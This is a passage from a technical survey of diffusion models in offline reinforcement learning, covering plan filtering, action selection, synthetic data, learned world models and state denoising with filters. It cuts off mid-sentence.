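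When the agent acts, SAGE computes an *energy* for the first K transitions of each plan:

E = (1/K) Σₜ ‖f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖₁.

The energy E is the average sum of absolute differences between the next state in the plan and the one that f predicts. If the plan contains only states, an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions. SAGE discards the 20% of plans with the highest energy. From the rest, it selects the plan with the highest J − 0.1E, where J is the critic's score, and executes its first action. All the experiments used K = 10. Longer stretches sometimes did worse because f's prediction errors accumulated.

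To check that the energy detects impossible transitions, the researchers shuffled the actions in a short part of a recorded trajectory and left the states unchanged. The energy rose sharply in that part. A randomly chosen corrupted step had a higher energy than a randomly chosen clean one 94 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the task group. In a Maze2D test with 500 candidate plans, ordinary selection picked routes that crossed walls or left the maze, and SAGE suppressed them.

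| Task group | Diffusion Veteran, rerun | With SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Kitchen | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| AntMaze | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Maze2D | 161.6 | 163.1 |

The gains are statistically significant except in Maze2D, where the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.5 to 3.5. The tests use 500 evaluation episodes per task, so they account for variation between episodes but not between separately trained models.

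Energy measures how closely a plan resembles the recorded dynamics, not quite whether it is feasible, so a real but rare transition may receive a high energy. The filter is also relative, so it discards a fifth of the plans even if all of them are feasible. If most are impossible, many of those pass the filter, and only the small penalty counts against them. SAGE is not designed to correct for luck, since winning the gamble is a possible transition. Because f gives only one prediction, it assigns some energy to any random outcome, whether or not the risk is worth taking.

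Earlier methods intervene while the sampler is still generating the plan. Lu and colleagues describe two of them. One predicts how badly a plan needs repair and guides the sampler away from plans that need a lot of it. The other, LoMAP, pulls partly denoised plans towards nearby recorded trajectories. Both raised Diffuser's average Maze2D score from 119.5 to about 136. On AntMaze, LoMAP scored 34.2, far below Diffusion Veteran, so removing impossible plans is not enough without a strong planner and critic.

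### Choosing the action that carries out the plan

Several actions may lead to the same planned state. An inverse dynamics model trained on recorded transitions prefers the one that the behaviour policy used most, even if another is more valuable. An and Zhou's method, DPDP, changes that preference. Let g be the next planned state. By Bayes' rule, the inverse dynamics model represents

p(a | s, g) ∝ P(g | s, a) · b(a | s),

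where P(g | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to g, and the behaviour policy b acts as the prior. DPDP replaces b with a policy q that a critic has helped to train:

p\*(a | s, g) ∝ P(g | s, a) · q(a | s) ∝ p(a | s, g) · q(a | s) / b(a | s).

The second form avoids having to learn P(g | s, a) directly.

Suppose that the behaviour policy brakes gently 80 per cent of the time and firmly 20 per cent. Gentle braking brings the car to the planned state with probability 0.5 and firm braking with probability 0.4. The ordinary inverse dynamics model then brakes gently 83 per cent of the time. If the critic-trained policy brakes firmly 70 per cent of the time, DPDP does so 65 per cent of the time. An action that can't lead to the planned state keeps a probability of zero, however high the critic's estimate of its value. DPDP therefore can't correct a plan that depends on luck. If the planned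 state is a win in the gamble, only the risky action can lead there, so DPDP chooses it.

An and Zhou use Diffusion-QL as the critic-trained policy and Diffusion Veteran as the planner. One network learns to denoise actions both with the planned state as input and with a dummy value in its place, so it represents the inverse dynamics model and the behaviour policy. The training-free version of DPDP combines three noise predictions at each denoising step:

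combined noise = ε̂(aᵏ, k, s, g) + ε̂_q(aᵏ, k, s) − ε̂(aᵏ, k, s, ∅),

where ε̂_q belongs to Diffusion-QL.

This sum is exact for clean actions but generally only approximate for noisy ones. In one of An and Zhou's Gaussian examples, the correct variance at a signal level of 0.5 is 1.75, but the sum corresponds to 1.94. After each denoising step except the last, they therefore apply a correction that moves the action slightly in the direction given by the combined prediction and adds fresh noise. One correction per step raised the AntMaze average from 79.2 to 82.4, but three reduced it to 73.0.

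The second version fine-tunes the inverse dynamics model instead. The model trains on pairs of actions, one from Diffusion-QL and one from the behaviour model, and shifts its probability towards the Diffusion-QL actions. A separate loss term keeps it close to the recorded actions. After training, it runs without Diffusion-QL or corrections.

For a fair comparison, An and Zhou retrained both parent methods with the same noise schedule for actions and averaged all results over five random seeds.

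| Method | AntMaze | Maze2D | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-QL, retrained | 81.4 | 158.2 | 88.8 |
| Diffusion Veteran, retrained | 81.2 | 159.5 | 83.4 |
| DPDP, training-free | 82.4 | 168.9 | 84.5 |
| DPDP, fine-tuned | 85.7 | 167.4 | 84.3 |

The two parent methods score almost the same in the mazes, which further weakens the claim that planners are better there. Combining them helped most in Maze2D, where both versions of DPDP beat the planner in every maze. The fine-tuned version's gain on AntMaze comes mainly from one dataset, where the score rose from 79.5 to 92.8. On the other three datasets it gained 0.6 to 3.4 points, and each score has a standard error of more than 2 points. On locomotion, DPDP scored about a point higher than the planner but four points lower than Diffusion-QL alone.

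A simpler alternative is to draw several actions from the inverse dynamics model and use the critic to choose one. With 16 candidates, this averaged 163.0 in Maze2D and achieved more than a third of the training-free version's gain. On locomotion, it changed most scores by less than a point. An and Zhou explain that the planned state already determines most of the action there, which also limits what DPDP can add.

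### The cost of planning

For each decision, Diffusion Veteran denoises 50 plans over 20 steps, which takes 1,000 evaluations of the planning network, plus 10 of the inverse dynamics model. An episode of 1,000 time steps therefore requires about a million evaluations. IDQL uses 160 or 640 evaluations per decision, and its network processes a single action instead of a whole plan. Diffusion Veteran can denoise the 50 plans in parallel, but its 30 denoising steps (20 for the plans and 10 for inverse dynamics) must run in order, while Diffusion-QL has five. Lu and colleagues, who built Diffusion Veteran, describe the computation that planners need as substantial.

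The agent can reduce the computation needed for planning by reusing its previous plan. Janner and colleagues added a little noise to the previous plan and denoised the result, instead of starting from pure noise. On one Walker2d dataset, a tenth of the usual denoising steps gave almost the same score. This works best when little has changed since the last plan, and an unexpected collision could make the old plan a poor starting point. The agent can also execute several actions before replanning. Executing ten actions per plan would cut the computation by a factor of ten, but the agent would ignore new observations in the meantime, as it does with action chunks.

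The additions to Diffusion Veteran vary in how much computation they need. SAGE increased the time per decision by 6.8 per cent. On the locomotion tasks, an evaluation run averaged 8.0 minutes with the training-free version of DPDP and 2.9 minutes with the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning requires 200,000 extra training steps, and both versions use Diffusion-QL, which must first be trained for a million steps.

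## Generating experience: synthetic data and learned simulators

A diffusion planner generates trajectories every time the agent acts. The alternative is to generate them beforehand and train an ordinary policy on them. That policy acts quickly and doesn't need the diffusion model once it is trained. How much it can learn depends on whether the generated trajectories represent what the behaviour policy would do, what the new policy would do, or what would follow from a given action.

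### Three distributions

Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, write the probability of a trajectory under a policy π as

p_π(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Here T gives the probability of the next state after an action. The formula gives the distribution of the recorded trajectories if π is replaced by the behaviour policy b, and the distribution of the trajectories that the policy in training would produce if π is replaced by that policy. The factors T are the same in both cases, and only they describe the environment, so a model of the environment has to take actions as input and predict what follows.

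Suppose a car can turn into a narrow road with a sharp bend. Braking at the bend earns a reward of 1, and failing to brake causes a crash and earns 0. The recorded drivers brake 90 per cent of the time and the new policy only 20 per cent, so turning into the road is worth 0.9 for the drivers and 0.2 for the new policy. A generator trained on the recorded trajectories will produce trajectories that earn 0.9 on average, whichever policy is being trained. A critic that learns from them will overvalue the turn and steer the new policy onto a road where it usually crashes.

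Trajectories of the new policy give the correct value for the road only until the policy changes. If the policy later learns to brake every time, the road's value becomes 1, but the estimate from the old trajectories is still 0.2. An environment model predicts 1 for braking and 0 for not braking, and the correct value for any policy can be calculated from these two predictions.

In principle, reweighting can make recorded trajectories represent those of the new policy. Each trajectory's weight is the product of π(a | s) / b(a | s) over its time steps. In the example, the ratio is 0.22 for braking and 8 for not braking, so a journey past ten such bends without braking would get a weight of more than a billion. Such journeys hardly ever occur in the data, and when one does, it outweighs all the others. Computing the ratio also requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, which are usually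 unknown.

### Generating more of the same data

*Synthetic Experience Replay* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2023) introduced SynthER, which uses a diffusion model to generate single transitions. The model learns the joint distribution of (s, a, r, s′) without conditioning, guidance or a policy. After training, it generates five million transitions, and a standard offline algorithm learns from these alone.

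The generated data worked about as well as the real data. On the locomotion tasks, TD3+BC averaged 59.0 on the original datasets and 60.0 on the generated ones, and IQL averaged 62.1 and 63.7. Data from older generative models worked much less well. On one HalfCheetah dataset, TD3+BC scored 45.9 with diffusion data, 27.1 with data from a variational autoencoder and 24.3 with data from a generative adversarial network.

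Matching the results of training on real data is a good test of a generator, but it gives no reason to use one. Synthetic data improved results when real data were scarce. Lu and colleagues cut the Walker2d datasets to between roughly 20,000 and 200,000 transitions, then generated five million from what was left. On the medium-expert data, generating from 3 per cent of the original transitions was enough to come close to the score from the full dataset.

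Generated data also helped TD3+BC benefit from a larger network. With about six times as many parameters, it averaged 59.5 when trained on the real locomotion data, hardly better than the small network, but 65.9 when trained on generated data, 11.7 per cent above the small network's score with real data. IQL did not improve with larger networks, nor did EDAC, which penalises uncertain value estimates.

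Synthetic data can help even when the diffusion model that generates them learned only from the original dataset. The model can interpolate between recorded transitions, which gives a policy trained on the results fewer chances to memorise individual ones. But the generated transitions contain no new measurements of the environment. If the dataset includes no driving on ice, for example, any transitions the model generates for ice have no data to support them.

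This works only if the interpolation is accurate. Lu and colleagues used the Walker2d simulator to check SynthER's generated transitions and, for comparison, recorded transitions with added noise, a common way to enlarge a dataset. SynthER's transitions were generally further from the recorded data than the noisy ones, but they matched the true dynamics much better. Walker2d's dynamics are fairly smooth apart from its foot contacts, so a task in which a small change determines success or failure would be a harder test.

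### Borrowing from other tasks

A generator can improve a policy more when it has learned from data that the policy's own dataset lacks. He, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Model is an Effective Planner and Data Synthesizer*, trained one model, MTDiff, on 45 tasks from Meta-World, a suite in which a simulated robot arm handles different objects. The data-generating version produces sequences of states, actions and rewards. A short segment of an expert demonstration specifies the task, and the model can also generate data for tasks outside the training set.

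For each test task, MTDiff added two million generated transitions to a dataset of one million, and TD3+BC learned from the combined data. The table compares this with S4RL, which enlarges the dataset by shifting recorded states along a critic's gradient.

| Task | Original data | With S4RL | With MTDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push (seen in training) | 28.6% | 28.7% | 74.7% |
| Disassemble (seen) | 60.2% | 52.2% | 69.0% |
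| Sweep-into (seen) | 91.8% | 90.5% | 92.9% |
| Hand-insert (unseen) | 30.6% | 60.2% | 70.9% |
| Box-close (unseen) | 23.5% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Bin-picking (unseen) | 42.1% | 72.2% | 55.7% |

MTDiff improved every task, but the much simpler S4RL did better on two of the three unseen ones. He et al. point out that S4RL trains its critic on the new task's whole dataset, while MTDiff generates from a single demonstration. But the policy had a million transitions from the new task anyway, so needing only one demonstration was no advantage here, and S4RL was the better choice for those two tasks.

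The evidence that other tasks helped is more direct. On coffee-push, success rose as the generator's training set grew from 10 tasks to 20 and 30, and a generator trained on coffee-push alone did worse. All these results are averages over only three seeds, and the baseline on coffee-push varied by more than 14 points.

### Moving the data towards the new policy

SynthER and MTDiff leave the gap between the recorded actions and the new policy's actions as it was. Policy-guided diffusion, the method of Jackson and colleagues, narrows it. The diffusion model learns sequences of states, actions and rewards from the dataset, and the policy in training then guides the sampler. Each denoising step does the following:

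1. Estimate the clean trajectory from the noisy one.
2. Compute the gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to the actions, and rescale it to a fixed length.
3. Shift the actions along this gradient, which makes them more likely under the policy.
4. Take an ordinary denoising step, which also adjusts the states.

The guidance weakens towards the end of the chain. For clean trajectories, the corresponding target is

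p(τ) ∝ p_b(τ) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ)^λ,

where λ sets the guidance strength. This differs from the new policy's distribution, which would require dividing by b as well. At the bend, λ = 1 gives braking a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and not braking a weight of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the car brakes in 69 per cent of the generated trajectories. The figure is 36 per cent for λ = 2 and 12 per cent for λ = 3, which overshoots the new policy's 20 per cent. Jackson and colleagues regard the pull towards the recorded actions as useful, because it keeps the trajectories where the model has data.

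In a random environment, the product also favours states in which the two policies agree. Suppose the road is dry or wet with equal probability, and each policy chooses between two actions. On a dry road both choose the first action 90 per cent of the time. On a wet road one chooses it 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. At λ = 1 the dry road gets a weight of 0.82 and the wet road 0.18, so 82 per cent of the generated journeys are on a dry road. A policy trained on them would have too little data from wet roads, where it differs most from the recorded drivers. The exact ratio π/b does not favour states in this way. The locomotion tasks would not reveal the problem, because MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind them, is close to deterministic.

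Jackson and colleagues generated 16,384 trajectories of 16 steps, trained the agent on them almost to convergence, and then generated a new set with the updated policy, for four rounds in all. The table gives average scores over nine locomotion datasets (random, medium and medium-replay) and three Maze2D datasets.

| Algorithm and tasks | Real data | Generated, unguided | Generated, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
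| TD3+BC, locomotion | 44.5 | 41.1 | 49.5 |
| IQL, locomotion | 46.9 | 47.0 | 47.9 |
| TD3+BC, Maze2D | 73.1 | 50.4 | 99.0 |
| IQL, Maze2D | 44.0 | 33.2 | 49.7 |

The main result is an 11.2 per cent gain for TD3+BC on locomotion. Three quarters of it comes from Hopper medium-replay, where the score rose from 58.6 to 91.9. Unguided synthetic data were often worse than real data, so not every generator matches real data as SynthER does. The guided Maze2D averages also have large standard errors, 14.5 points for TD3+BC and 9.5 for IQL.

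### Compounding error

The usual way to simulate a new policy is to learn a model of one time step and apply it repeatedly. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and that prediction becomes the input for the following step. Training uses real states as inputs, so the model never learns to handle the slight errors in its own predictions.

If each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and the dynamics multiply existing error by 1.2 at each step, the total error is about 0.07 after 5 steps and about 14 after 31. Simulated trajectories therefore rarely run for more than five steps. To cover more situations, they usually start from states in the dataset, which keeps them close to states the behaviour policy visited.

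A diffusion model can predict a whole sequence of states at once. Its training loss penalises errors at later steps directly, and each denoising step revises all the states together, so an early mistake need not spread to later states. But the model has to learn a much larger output from the same data.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion World Model*, built such a model for training a critic. It takes the current state, the current action and a target return, and predicts the next seven states along with the rewards. The critic's training target is then

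r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_{H−1} + γᴴQ(ŝ_H, π(ŝ_H)),

where the hats mark generated values. The first H rewards come from the model, and the critic only has to estimate what follows.

The tests covered nine D4RL locomotion datasets and three offline algorithms. The average score across the algorithms was 44.6 with one-step models and 64.3 with the diffusion model, a gain of 44 per cent. Performance with one-step models usually peaked at one or two simulated steps and then fell, while the diffusion versions still performed well at 31. However, the same algorithms did about as well with no model, so the 44 per cent gain mostly reflects how much the one-step models had lowered scores. TD3+BC scored 69.3 without the diffusion model and 67.9 with it, while IQL scored 60.1 without it and 64.1 with it.

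The comparison changes the policy being simulated as well as the type of model. The one-step model simulates the new policy, whereas the diffusion model receives only the first action and fills in the rest from the data. At the bend, the diffusion model would predict a return of about 0.9 for turning into the road, or more if the target return is high, although the new policy would get 0.2. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the policy has no influence on the generated future and present this as regularisation. Some of the stability at long horizons may therefore come from staying with the recorded behaviour, which is easier to predict. A fairer comparison replaced the diffusion model with a transformer that predicts one step at a time. With the transformer, TD3+BC scored 44.2 and IQL 51.9, so diffusion did help.

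### Simulating the new policy in one pass

*World Models via Policy-Guided Trajectory Diffusion* (Rigter, Yamada and Posner, 2023) introduces PolyGRAD, which generates several steps at once while still following the new policy. This is difficult because the policy needs the future states to choose actions, and those states depend on the actions. PolyGRAD starts with random states and actions and refines them together. At each denoising step, the diffusion model uses the current actions to denoise the states and rewards. PolyGRAD then moves the actions towards those the policy would choose in the estimated clean states.

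This resembles policy-guided diffusion, except that PolyGRAD's model learns only what follows from given actions. The model in policy-guided diffusion also learns the recorded actions, so the behaviour policy continues to influence its samples. Rigter and colleagues also adjust the size of the action updates automatically until the spread of the generated actions matches the policy's. This failed for nearly deterministic policies, with a standard deviation below 0.1, and large policy updates could make training collapse.

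PolyGRAD, which learns online, beat three standard algorithms that learn only from the current policy's real experience on three MuJoCo tasks. It did worse than DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a one-step model of compressed states, even though PolyGRAD predicted states more accurately. Rigter and colleagues suggest that DreamerV3's prediction errors may look large because it is trained only partly to reconstruct the original state accurately.

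In the accuracy tests reported with PolyGRAD, a one-step diffusion model, applied repeatedly, tended to be the most accurate overall. Its errors were very small, so little error accumulated over the steps, but it was the slowest model because it runs a full denoising chain for every simulated time step. PolyGRAD was best on Walker2d when it generated 10 steps, but its errors grew when it was trained to generate 50 or 200.

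Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *Diffusion Model Predictive Control*. Their multi-step diffusion model had lower errors than a one-step diffusion model over sequences of up to 256 steps on the D4RL locomotion tasks. The two studies used different data, networks and error measures, so neither settles the question.

### Separate models of actions and outcomes

Diffuser learns states and actions jointly, but D-MPC, a planning method by Zhou and colleagues, shows the practical value of modelling them separately. One diffusion model proposes action sequences and another predicts the states that would follow. At each time step, the agent samples a set of proposals, predicts the outcome of each, scores them with a learned objective and executes the first action of the best one.

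D-MPC averaged 66.0 on six locomotion datasets, compared with 63.8 for Diffuser and 67.5 for IQL. The next table varies its two components.

| Action proposals | One-step ordinary network | One-step diffusion | Step-by-step transformer | Multi-step diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step diffusion | 52.9 | 53.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Multi-step diffusion | 57.1 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 66.0 |

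Most of the improvement from better dynamics models comes from predicting many steps at once, since one-step diffusion was hardly better than an ordinary one-step network. But predicting many steps at once needs an expressive model. When Zhou and colleagues used ordinary networks to produce whole sequences of both actions and states, the score was only 50.0.

The user can replace the objective without retraining the model. When the objective rewarded a particular body height, a model trained on Walker2d's medium-replay data made the simulated robot lunge forward with its head down, balance or jump repeatedly, depending on the height. Diffuser adapted to these objectives about as well.

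When the robot itself changed, retraining helped D-MPC but hurt Diffuser. Zhou and colleagues limited the torque in one foot joint, and D-MPC's score fell from 76.2 to 22.7. They then collected 100 episodes with the defective robot and retrained only the dynamics model, which raised the score to 30.7. Diffuser scored 25.9 with the defect and 6.8 after retraining on the same data. Diffuser's single model had to learn the clumsy actions in the new data along with the new dynamics, whereas D-MPC could keep its old action proposals. Even so, D-MPC recovered only about 15 per cent of what it had lost. Its proposals were learned from an undamaged robot and may not include the best way to walk with a weak foot.

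A model that predicts the outcome of a whole action sequence can be wrong in random environments, because the recorded actions may be reactions to chance events. Suppose the car ahead brakes half the time, and the recorded drivers brake one step later if and only if it does. Given a sequence in which the driver never brakes, a model trained on these records will predict that the car ahead keeps going, as it always did in the data when the driver didn't brake. The planner then treats the road as clear, when the real chance of that is one half. A one-step model avoids this error because it predicts what the car ahead does before it receives the driver's next action. PolyGRAD's model also receives the whole action sequence, so it could make the same error, and the MuJoCo tests, again, would not expose it.

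Like other planners, D-MPC is slow. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to copy its planned actions, and this network scored 65.1, compared with 41.9 for a network that copied the recorded actions. The small network therefore kept most of the benefit of planning without needing a diffusion model at run time.

### Simulators that generate images

The models so far predict joint angles and velocities. DIAMOND (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024, *Diffusion for World Modeling*) predicts the next frame of an Atari game. Ding and colleagues describe it as a one-step model that takes recent observations and actions as input, with the policy trained inside it by reinforcement learning. On a benchmark that allows about two hours of real play per game, DIAMOND reached a mean score of 1.46, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference. The policies were scored on the real games, but the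 setting is online, so new play could correct the model wherever the policy went.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learns a video model from recorded Minecraft play, using an objective related to diffusion and flow matching. Its policy first copied the human players, then improved by reinforcement learning inside the model, without interacting with the game. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes many thousands of mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it in the real game after learning from offline data alone. It succeeded in only 0.7 per cent of episodes, so the result shows that such training can work over very long tasks, but hardly that it works reliably.

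Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to a physical robot arm in *Ctrl-World*. They ran an existing robot policy inside a video diffusion model, kept the imagined trajectories that succeeded and fine-tuned the policy on them. The success rate on the real arm rose from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent. However, the method is closer to cloning selected successes than to reinforcement learning, and it started from a policy that could already do many tasks.

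Video models need to store information about what has left the frame, or a room may look different when the agent looks back. Ding develops models with explicit memory for this reason, and notes that a world model's benefits depend critically on its accuracy and computational efficiency.

### When the policy exploits the simulator

A policy trained in a simulator maximises the simulated return, including any part that comes from the simulator's errors. Suppose a learned model wrongly predicts that a car can pass through a barrier by making a manoeuvre that accounts for one in a thousand recorded actions. The error would barely affect the model's score in an accuracy test on recorded data. But if the manoeuvre is a shortcut, training will make the policy use it at every opportunity. A policy exploits a critic's overestimates in the same way. Jackson and colleagues observe that simulating the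 new policy in a learned model only moves the generalisation problem into that model.

One defence is to penalise uncertainty, as in two earlier methods that Ding and colleagues describe, both of which use one-step models. MOPO subtracts a penalty for the model's uncertainty from the predicted reward, so a manoeuvre with a predicted reward of 10 and a penalty of 6 scores 4, less than a familiar one worth 5. MOReL ends the simulated episode with a negative reward when the uncertainty is too high. Both need a good estimate of uncertainty, but several models trained on the same data may make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right.

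These older defences remain competitive. On the six locomotion datasets in Zhou and colleagues' table, MOReL averages 66.5, slightly more than D-MPC. Ding and colleagues compared three algorithms, and the one with a MOPO-style penalty scored highest with one-step models, at 53.7, but lowest with the diffusion model, at 61.0. The penalty may matter less when the generated trajectories already follow the data, although the three algorithms also differ in other ways.

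Policy-guided diffusion and D-MPC limit the exploitation of model errors by staying near the recorded actions, but this also limits how far the policy can improve. Unlike DIAMOND, offline methods can't correct the model with new experience.

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy on deliberately unfavourable trajectories. Their method, AD-RRL, aims to maximise the *conditional value at risk*, the average return over the worst fraction α of trajectories. If eight of ten equally likely trajectories return 100 and the other two return 10 and 30, the average return is 84, but the conditional value at risk for α = 0.2 is 20.

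An adversary that reweights the trajectories can produce the same number if the weights average 1 and none exceeds 1/α. Here the adversary would give the two bad trajectories a weight of 5 each and the rest 0. AD-RRL approximates this adversary by reversing the sign of the usual reward guidance, so each denoising step moves the trajectory towards a lower predicted return. The strength of the guidance depends on α and, in theory, keeps the total distortion within the adversary's limit with many denoising steps. The guidance changes only the states, and PolyGRAD's procedure then fits the actions to the policy.

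Foffano and colleagues trained AD-RRL online in standard MuJoCo environments, then changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength and tested the policies without retraining. In most of these tests, AD-RRL did better than PolyGRAD and several methods designed for robustness. It lost little performance in the unmodified environments, averaging 4,358 on Walker to PolyGRAD's 3,489 and 3,280 on Hopper to PolyGRAD's 3,347. They did not test it on physical robots.

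Performance still dropped under extreme changes in some environments. Foffano and colleagues suggest this is because the generated trajectories have to remain plausible under the learned dynamics, so the model rarely produces such conditions. The same limit applies when a policy exploits errors in the model. If the model has learned that cars can pass through the barrier, a search for bad outcomes inside it may never find the crash.

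## Recovering the true state from a noisy observation

The policies, planners and simulators described so far assume that the agent sees the true state when it acts. A deployed agent must rely on its sensors, which may be wrong. A GPS error may place a vehicle in the next lane, and a faulty position sensor may misreport the angle of a robot's elbow. Even small errors can ruin a policy. Diffusion-QL, the diffusion policy trained with a critic, scores 92.9 on HalfCheetah's expert data when the readings are exact. When Yang and Xu added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the readings, the score fell to 4.8.

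In state denoising, a policy trained on clean states must act when the agent receives only a faulty observation oₜ of the true state sₜ at each time step. A denoiser estimates the true state from oₜ, the last action and the earlier history, and the unchanged policy acts on this estimate, ŝₜ. The faults affect only the agent's observations, so state transitions and rewards still depend on the true state.

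### Robust policies and one-step predictors

One alternative is to train a policy that tolerates errors in the observation. In the standard formulation, set out in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), an adversary may change every entry of the observed state by up to a fixed amount, and the policy maximises its return despite those changes. Training against an adversary normally requires new trials, so it does not transfer to offline learning. The offline method RORL instead smooths the critic and the policy so that similar states receive similar values and actions.

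A robust policy tolerates uncertainty about the state without reducing it. For example, a driver who knows the car's position only to within half a metre can stay safe by slowing down, but might be able to drive faster if the exact position were known. Yang and Xu criticise smoothed policies as too conservative and too sensitive to the size of the noise.

A one-step predictor has the opposite limitation. It computes the current state from the previous estimate and the last action, and ignores the new reading. If the starting state is known and each prediction adds an independent error with variance 0.002, the variance after 100 time steps is 0.2, a standard deviation of about 0.45. A sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 0.2 would by then be more accurate.

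### Combining a prediction with a reading

A filter uses both. Suppose a predictor puts a joint's position at 1.0 with variance 0.01, and the sensor reads 1.3 with variance 0.04. If the two errors are Gaussian and independent, the best estimate weights each number by the inverse of its variance:

ŝ = (1.0/0.01 + 1.3/0.04) / (1/0.01 + 1/0.04) = 132.5/125 = 1.06.

The estimate moves a fifth of the way from the prediction to the reading. Its variance is 1/125 = 0.008, lower than that of either the prediction or the reading.

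A Kalman filter repeats this calculation at every time step. It moves the estimate forward with a linear model of the dynamics, adds the uncertainty of the movement to the variance, and combines the result with the next reading. If the movement adds a variance of 0.002, the next prediction again has a variance of 0.01. Unlike the predictor's error, the filter's error therefore stays at the same level however long the episode lasts.

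The Kalman filter is exact only when the dynamics are linear and all errors are Gaussian. The general version keeps a *belief* b(s), a probability distribution over the possible true states. *VOiLA* (2026), a planning method for agents that cannot see the full state, gives the standard update after an action a and an observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

The sum predicts the next state from the previous belief, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) explains that the update needs only the previous belief, the last action and the latest observation, because the belief summarises the whole history.

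### Beliefs with several peaks

Suppose a ball rolls towards the end of a wall. With equal probability, it has either bounced back to position 0.9 or passed the wall and reached 1.5. The sensor reads 1.3, again with variance 0.04. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ball is at 1.5 is 82 per cent, and the probability that it is at 0.9 is 18 per cent. A Gaussian filter replaces the two possible positions with a single peak at 1.2 and variance 0.09, then combines this with the reading to estimate a position of 1.27, although the ball can only be at 0.9 or 1.5.

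*Flow-based Recurrent Belief State Learning for POMDPs* (2022) describes the same weakness. Gaussian beliefs can overlap or leave gaps where the true beliefs do not, and make it harder to predict several possible futures. A diffusion model can represent separate peaks in a belief just as it represents separate clusters of actions. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that does not know where it is in a maze. If it moves three steps north and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. In the paper's illustration, the agent could be in any of four regions, and a diffusion model conditioned on its recent movements generated candidates in all four.

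Some diffusion filters represent the belief as a set of samples. *DiffPF* (2025) moves the samples forward with a dynamics model, then uses a diffusion model conditioned on the predicted samples and the new observation to generate a new set of equally weighted samples. *DnD Filter* (2025) also conditions on a prediction and an observation, but moves a single estimated state forward.

### How DMBP estimates a state

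DMBP, the method that Yang and Xu introduced for offline reinforcement learning, has no separate model of the dynamics. One diffusion network learns how the current state relates to the last action and to earlier states. At each time step t, the agent does the following:

1. Multiply the observation oₜ by √ᾱᵏ, so that it resembles a state after k steps of the noising process.
2. For i = k down to 1, use the network to predict the noise from the current noisy state, the last action aₜ₋₁ and the last four state estimates, and take an ordinary denoising step.
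3. Run this chain 50 times in parallel and average the results to obtain ŝₜ.
4. Choose an action with the policy as if ŝₜ were the true state, and store the estimate and the action for the next time step.

The rescaling in step 1 follows from the jump formula. A state after k noising steps is √ᾱᵏ · s + √(1 − ᾱᵏ) · ε. If the sensor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the rescaled observation is √ᾱᵏ · s + √ᾱᵏ · σ · ε. The two match when

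σ² = (1 − ᾱᵏ) / ᾱᵏ.

An image generator's noise schedule would cover this range in a few coarse steps, since most of it is devoted to much noisier samples. Yang and Xu's schedule concentrates on small noise, with

1 − αᵏ = exp(−24.552 / (k + 3.065) − 3.170),

and ends after ten steps, when the cumulative signal level is still 0.973. By the matching formula, four steps correspond to a sensor noise of 0.05, seven to 0.10, nine to 0.15 and all ten to 0.17.

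If k matches the noise and the network is ideal, the 50 samples come from the belief given the observation, the last action and the history. In the joint example, they would centre on 1.06 with a variance of 0.008, and their average would differ from 1.06 by about 0.013. A good state denoiser therefore estimates the state as a filter would, but without requiring explicit dynamics or assuming that they are linear.

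Unlike a full filter, DMBP stores only its state estimates and no measure of their uncertainty. A Kalman filter carries forward the variance of its last estimate and uses it to weight that estimate against the new observation. In DMBP, the weight given to past estimates depends on how accurate such estimates usually were in training.

Yang and Xu average the samples to keep the estimate from falling outside the distribution of real states. This works when the belief has a single peak. In the example of the ball and the wall, however, the average is about 1.39, which is again a position where the ball cannot be. Choosing the larger cluster of samples would give the right position 82 per cent of the time. By averaging, DMBP gives up most of the advantage of a diffusion model over a Gaussian filter when beliefs have several peaks. Such beliefs are probably rare in locomotion tasks with small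 noise and nearly deterministic dynamics.

Yang and Xu found that feeding the whole history and the action directly into one network gave poor noise estimates, possibly because the most recent state estimate is far more informative than the older ones. DMBP instead uses a U-Net to extract information from the history. A smaller network then combines this information with the noisy state, the last action and a separate copy of the latest state estimate.

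### Training on its own estimates

With the ordinary denoising loss, the network would receive only true earlier states during training, so, like a one-step simulator, it would never learn to handle errors in its own estimates.

The joint example shows how this goes wrong. If the previous state is known exactly, the prediction's only error comes from the movement, with variance 0.002, and the best weight on a reading with variance 0.04 is about 5 per cent. In use, the previous estimate also has an error, so the best weight is 20 per cent. A filter that keeps the 5 per cent weight corrects its mistakes too slowly, and its error variance settles at about 0.020 instead of 0.008. In a nonlinear task the result can be worse, because an inaccurate history may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

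Yang and Xu therefore train the network partly on its own output. They take a short stretch of a recorded trajectory and add noise of the same level i to M consecutive states, starting at time t. The network denoises the first of these with the true history as input. One jump then gives an estimate of the clean state,

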